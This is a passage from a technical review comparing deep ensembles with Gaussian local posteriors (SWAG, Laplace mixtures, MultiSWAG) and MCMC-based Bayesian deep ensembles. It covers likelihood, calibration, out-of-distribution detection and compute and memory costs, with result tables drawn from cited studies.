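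A more accurate Gaussian doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) replaced the measured curvature in last-layer Laplace with an identity matrix, which discards the information about the shape of the posterior. This simplified Gaussian beat the usual versions in five of six OpenOOD tests.

SWAG loses little detection performance on average, but the loss varies widely between tasks. On Fashion-MNIST, it was worse than ordinary SGD both in detection and in NLL on familiar images (0.342 against 0.293), which suggests a badly fitted Gaussian and not only a missing mode. On Tiny ImageNet, its AUROC of 0.560 was close to guessing, but the best method in that comparison reached only 0.571. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* also finds that the best approximation for detection depends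 on the dataset and the network.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) found that SWAG was the best method for detecting some corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, but that it was extremely sensitive to its settings. Deep ensembles did very well with a small network and got worse as the network grew. In one comparison, each method could store only three vectors the size of the network's weights, which would limit an ensemble to three members. For a large network under such a limit, an ensemble's advantage over one Gaussian may be smaller than the CIFAR-10 figures suggest.

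## Whether a Gaussian around each solution improves an ensemble

A deep ensemble covers several modes but represents each by a single point. Fitting a Gaussian around each trained network should capture the spread within modes as well as the differences between them. In experiments, this improves ensembles of a few networks. With ten or more networks, the Gaussians usually make predictions on familiar data slightly worse, but they still help a little in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

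### The ensemble as a limit of the mixture

Take $M$ separately trained networks and fit a Gaussian with mean $m_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ around each. The mixture is

$$q_\lambda(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(m_k,\ \lambda\Sigma_k)$$

where the mixture weights $\pi_k$ add up to one, and $\lambda$ scales all the covariances together. The fitted mixture has $\lambda = 1$. MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov introduced, uses SWAG Gaussians and gives every network the same weight, $1/M$.

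Let $f(w)$ be the probability that a network gives to some class. For small $\lambda$, the mixture's average prediction is

$$\sum_k \pi_k f(m_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k \pi_k\, \text{tr}\bigl(\nabla^2 f(m_k)\,\Sigma_k\bigr) + \dots$$

The first-order terms vanish because each Gaussian is symmetric around its mean. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, only the first sum remains. If the Gaussians are weighted equally and centered on the trained solutions, that sum is the prediction of a deep ensemble. If they are centered on SWA solutions, it is the prediction of an ensemble of SWA networks, which Wilson and Izmailov call MultiSWA.

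The second sum is an average over members, so adding networks doesn't shrink it. This suggests why Gaussians might help small ensembles and harm large ones. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar image, the variance was 0.0025 within modes and 0.1206 between them. If each ordinary network is like a random draw from its mode, an ensemble of $M$ has an expected squared error of $0.1231/M$. Averaging many samples from a perfect Gaussian in every mode would lower this to $0.1206/M$. But if imperfect Gaussians shift the average prediction by 0.02, they add 0.0004 to the squared error, so they help only when $0.0025/M$ is more than 0.0004, which means at most six networks. The example ignores any systematic error in the ordinary networks, so the real crossover could be elsewhere.

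### Early evidence for and against

Wilson and Izmailov tested MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They trained up to ten small residual networks and drew 20 samples from the Gaussian around each network's solution. On heavily corrupted images, MultiSWAG had a clearly lower NLL than a deep ensemble, even with many networks. On lightly corrupted images, its advantage was largest with a few networks.

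MultiSWA also beat the deep ensemble with the same number of networks to train and run, so some of MultiSWAG's gain came from better means rather than from the Gaussians. MultiSWAG did better than MultiSWA, so sampling from the Gaussians also helped on these images.

In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) instead put a Laplace approximation around each network. This works with networks that are already trained and adds little computation or memory to an ordinary ensemble. It also has a theoretical advantage far from the data, where Kristiadi and colleagues' limit on confidence applies to each Gaussian and so to their average. An ordinary ensemble whose members agree on the class has no such limit.

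Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, found little or no benefit from exploring each mode. They trained ensembles of one to sixteen networks on CIFAR-10, with three architectures, and compared several ways of adding variety around each solution. Two of these methods sampled only the last layer's weights, one from a variational approximation and the other with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a weighted subset of the training data. In most cases, neither changed the Brier score much.

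They also continued training each network at a small constant learning rate. Keeping only the final weights improved the ensemble considerably for two of the three architectures. Keeping the weights from each of the last ten epochs gave almost identical results, so the improvement came from the extra training rather than the extra samples. Holodnak and Wollaber think their simple methods failed to find enough variety and that a larger learning rate might have found more, so they do not conclude that exploring modes is useless. They averaged the saved weights' predictions directly, without fitting a Gaussian, so the experiment did not test MultiSWAG itself.

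### Thirty networks for each task

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. They used a small and a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the small one on CIFAR-100, a small language model classifying sentence sentiment, and a network predicting a molecular energy. In each of these five settings, they trained 30 networks from different random starts, then formed 30 random ensembles each of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks.

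They gave every network three kinds of local posterior: a SWAG Gaussian, a last-layer Laplace Gaussian, and the same Laplace Gaussian reshaped by a normalising flow, a learned transformation that can make it non-Gaussian. Each mixture used 200 samples, divided equally among its members. They also tested ensembles of SWA networks, which have no local spread. The table ranks the five methods by the likelihood of familiar test data, averaged over the tasks, where 1 is the best possible rank.

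| Networks | Ordinary | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The ranking of the methods almost reverses as the ensemble grows from one network to twenty. SWAG still leads with five networks, but only narrowly. With ten and twenty, the two methods without local spread rank best on both likelihood and calibration.

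Ranks hide the size of the differences, which were often small. The next table gives the NLL on CIFAR-100.

| Networks | Ordinary | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.779 |

Adding networks improved every method, and it mattered far more than the choice of method. Going from one ordinary network to five lowered the NLL by 0.223, while fitting a SWAG Gaussian around one network lowered it by 0.062.

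On the molecules, however, 20 SWAG Gaussians had a slightly better likelihood than 20 ordinary networks, though 20 SWA networks did better still. Ensembles of networks with Monte Carlo dropout also beat ordinary ensembles of 20 on the molecules and the sentences. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that dropout reduced overfitting during training on these tasks, which would help even without averaging within modes.

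### Why the Gaussians stop helping

Jordahn and colleagues first ruled out two simple explanations. More samples would not have helped, because the likelihood had stopped improving by 200 samples. Unequal mixture weights would not have helped either, because the weights that gave the best predictions on held-out images were almost exactly equal.

They then varied $\lambda$ from 1 down to 0.001 for the small Wide ResNet. At the smallest value, SWAG is almost the same as SWA, and Laplace is almost the same as the ordinary ensemble. Shrinking the Gaussians improved the likelihood in nearly every case. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of five or ten SWAG Gaussians did best at an intermediate width, where they beat both the full-width mixture and the ordinary ensemble. So some local spread helped there, but the fitted Gaussians were too wide. The researchers measured these likelihoods on the test set, so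 anyone using the method would have to choose $\lambda$ on separate data and might gain slightly less.

The likely problem is underconfidence. Jordahn and colleagues tuned the SWAG learning rate and the Laplace prior for each network separately, which made each one well calibrated. They cite earlier work showing that an average of calibrated models can be underconfident, and their CIFAR-100 results are consistent with this. One SWAG Gaussian had an accuracy of 74.4% and an ECE of 0.020, so its average confidence was at most about 0.764. Averaging over more networks can't raise the average confidence above that of the members, but it raised accuracy to 79.4%, so the mixture of 20 must have been underconfident by roughly 0.03 or more. Its ECE was 0.079.

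Ordinary networks have an initial advantage in ensembles because they are usually overconfident. A single network had an ECE of 0.066, and averaging two lowered it to 0.019, probably because lower confidence and higher accuracy cancelled most of the original error. With 20 networks, the ECE rose again to 0.049. Holodnak and Wollaber saw a similar pattern, with calibration error sometimes lowest at about three networks.

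This may also explain why MultiSWAG did so well on heavily corrupted images. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, a deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but clearly overconfident on the most corrupted ones. The extra spread that corrects this overconfidence makes the ensemble underconfident on ordinary images. If this explanation is right, tuning the temperature or width for the whole mixture, rather than for each network separately, could recover some of the lost likelihood. Jordahn and colleagues suggest joint tuning but tested it only by varying $\lambda$.

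Part of the apparent benefit of sampling around each solution comes from SWA's shifted mean. On the molecules, and for the small network on CIFAR-10, 20 SWA networks did better than either 20 ordinary networks or 20 SWAG Gaussians, so shifting the mean helped but sampling around it made the results worse. For the large network on CIFAR-10, the NLL with 20 networks was 0.120 for the ordinary ensemble, 0.130 for SWA and 0.127 for SWAG, so the shifted mean was worse and sampling made up part of the difference. The researchers chose separate learning rates for SWA and SWAG, so these comparisons don't perfectly separate the two effects.

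Jordahn and colleagues offer further explanations, whose effects they could not separate. The approximations are crude, since two of the three are Gaussian and the Laplace versions ignore uncertainty in all layers but the last. The prior over weights may be poor. The Gaussians also depend on how the weights represent a function, as Roy and colleagues showed. The experiments are therefore evidence against these particular Gaussians, but they don't show that exact averaging within each mode would make a large ensemble worse.

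### Detection with several Gaussians

The mixtures still detected unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary ensembles did, as Wilson and Izmailov had also found, and Eschenhagen and colleagues too. Jordahn and colleagues tested the image classifiers on house numbers and on images from the other CIFAR dataset, the language model on financial news, and the molecule network on a different collection of molecules. With few networks, the mixtures had better likelihoods on familiar data and higher AUROCs than ordinary ensembles. With ten or twenty, their AUROCs were only very slightly higher, and their likelihoods on familiar data were worse.

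Even that small margin may overstate the benefit of the Gaussians. The researchers compared each ordinary ensemble with whichever mixture had the highest AUROC for that task and size, and the best of several methods will often win partly by chance. On the molecules, SWA ensembles again did better than SWAG mixtures.

A mixture can detect unfamiliar inputs better and still have a worse likelihood. If its predictions are too uncertain on all inputs, its NLL is worse, but it can still assign higher uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, and AUROC measures only that ranking. Recalibrating the mixture as a whole might therefore remove some of the apparent trade-off.

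### Costs at an equal budget

Comparing five SWAG Gaussians with five ordinary networks doesn't account for the extra training that SWAG needed. Jordahn and colleagues ran SGD for another 100 epochs to fit each Gaussian, except for the large Wide ResNet, where they used 25. They had trained the small Wide ResNet and the language model for at most 100 epochs, so for these two models, one SWAG Gaussian required about as much training as two ordinary networks. The table compares the NLLs of SWAG and ordinary networks at roughly equal amounts of training, with SWAG first in each cell.

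| SWAG Gaussians and ordinary networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.180, 0.175 | 0.960, 0.885 | 0.401, 0.397 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.149, 0.143 | 0.802, 0.770 | 0.397, 0.389 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.145, 0.139 | 0.782, 0.755 | 0.396, 0.388 |

Ordinary networks did better in every comparison, although some of the margins were small. The table also leaves out the computation used to tune SWAG. Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 learning rates for every network, for 100 epochs each, which took as much computation as training 21 more small networks. A practitioner could tune less thoroughly, perhaps with somewhat worse results.

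SWAG is easier to justify for the large Wide ResNet, because it adds only 25 epochs to the 200 the network had already trained for. One Gaussian had an NLL of 0.146, compared with 0.161 for an ensemble of two ordinary networks and 0.134 for an ensemble of five. Fitting a Gaussian is therefore most attractive when a little more training is enough and a second full run would take a lot of compute.

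The ordinary ensemble has a larger advantage in memory and prediction compute. For $M$ networks with $d$ weights each, it stores $Md$ numbers, while MultiSWAG stores about $MKd$ if it keeps $K$ deviations per network. With eleven million weights of four bytes, five ordinary networks take 0.22 gigabytes. Five SWAG Gaussians take 4.8 gigabytes with 20 deviations each, and about 22 with the 100 deviations that Jordahn and colleagues used for most networks. Prediction takes five network passes for the ensemble. With the number of samples Jordahn and colleagues used, the mixture takes 200 passes, plus the work of drawing the samples.

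Last-layer Laplace avoids most of these passes because each network runs its earlier layers once per input and repeats only the last layer. The memory it needs depends on the size of that layer. A full covariance matrix for 5,130 last-layer weights has 26 million entries, more than twice the number of weights in an 11-million-weight network. Jordahn and colleagues still recommend last-layer methods when memory at prediction time rules out a large ensemble, and ordinary ensembles otherwise.

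### Sampling around several modes

An alternative to fitting Gaussians is to start a Markov chain from each trained network, as Sommer and colleagues recommend. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) describes this two-stage approach, also known as a Bayesian deep ensemble. According to *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), such ensembles have given some of the best uncertainty estimates of any Bayesian neural networks. That paper adapts one of the samplers to work with small batches of data, making the sampler practical for larger problems.

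Hülskamp and colleagues compared this kind of sampling with ordinary ensembles in their networks for tabular data. They started chains from every ensemble member, using two samplers, one of them from the paper on mini-batch noise. The chains removed some of the avoidable error, but less than the ordinary ensemble did. With the same amount of computation at prediction time, the ordinary ensemble gave most of the available improvement, and it had no sampler settings to tune. Training computation also favors the ordinary ensemble if, as Sommer and Rügamer estimate, running a chain takes about as long as training the network it starts from. Five networks with a chain from each would then require about as much computation as ten ordinary networks.

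Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, studied when a mixture of Laplace Gaussians is close to the exact posterior. Their mixture weights are not equal. Each is proportional to the volume under its Gaussian,

$$\pi_k \propto e^{-\mathcal{L}(\hat{w}_k)}\,|A_k|^{-1/2}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the total penalised loss and $A_k$ its curvature matrix at solution $\hat{w}_k$. If two modes are equally high but one has four times the curvature in a single direction, it is half as wide there and gets a weight of 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the other.

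They proved that the mixture's distance from the posterior shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ measures how strongly the data concentrate the posterior. Importance sampling can correct the remaining error by giving each sample a weight $v_i$ proportional to its posterior density divided by its density under the mixture. The effective number of samples is $(\sum v_i)^2/\sum v_i^2$. Four samples with equal weights count as four, while four with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 count as only 1.6. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches the actual number.

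These results do not yet justify MultiSWAG or Laplace mixtures for large networks. The guarantee with explicit constants needs $n$ to grow at least as fast as the cube of the number of weights, and the theory assumes that all relevant modes have been found. Egéa and colleagues' neural network example has seven parameters and eight modes. With its activation function, swapping the two hidden units or flipping the sign of either leaves the output unchanged, which gives exactly eight equivalent settings. The modes therefore appear to be copies of one function, so one of them would be enough for prediction.

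The formula for the weights is also impractical for image classifiers. If two solutions differ by only 0.001 in average loss over 50,000 training images, their posterior densities differ by a factor of $e^{50}$. Unless differences in width compensated, one network would receive practically all the weight and the ensemble would lose its variety. Equal weights describe the posterior less accurately but are much safer for prediction.

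### Choices with one, five or twenty training runs

Someone with one trained network and too little compute for another full training run has good reason to fit a Gaussian. SWAG improved the likelihood of familiar data in all five combinations of task and network that Jordahn and colleagues tested. With enough compute for a second full run, training another network is usually better, since two ordinary networks beat one SWAG Gaussian in four of the five combinations.

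With five runs, the choice depends on the data and on how much compute is available for prediction. SWAG, SWA and ordinary ensembles ranked about equally on familiar data. Averaging each network's late weights is worth trying first because it adds no compute at prediction time, but it needs a check on held-out data, since it worsened the NLL of five networks from 0.393 to 0.430 on the sentences. If the inputs are likely to be heavily corrupted, full Gaussians are more promising, preferably with one width tuned for the whole ensemble.

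With twenty separately trained networks, an ordinary ensemble is the sensible default. Adding a Gaussian around each solution is hard to justify unless a very small gain in detection is worth many more forward passes per prediction. This assumes that the runs start from different random weights, since runs that fine-tune the same pretrained network may all stay in one mode.
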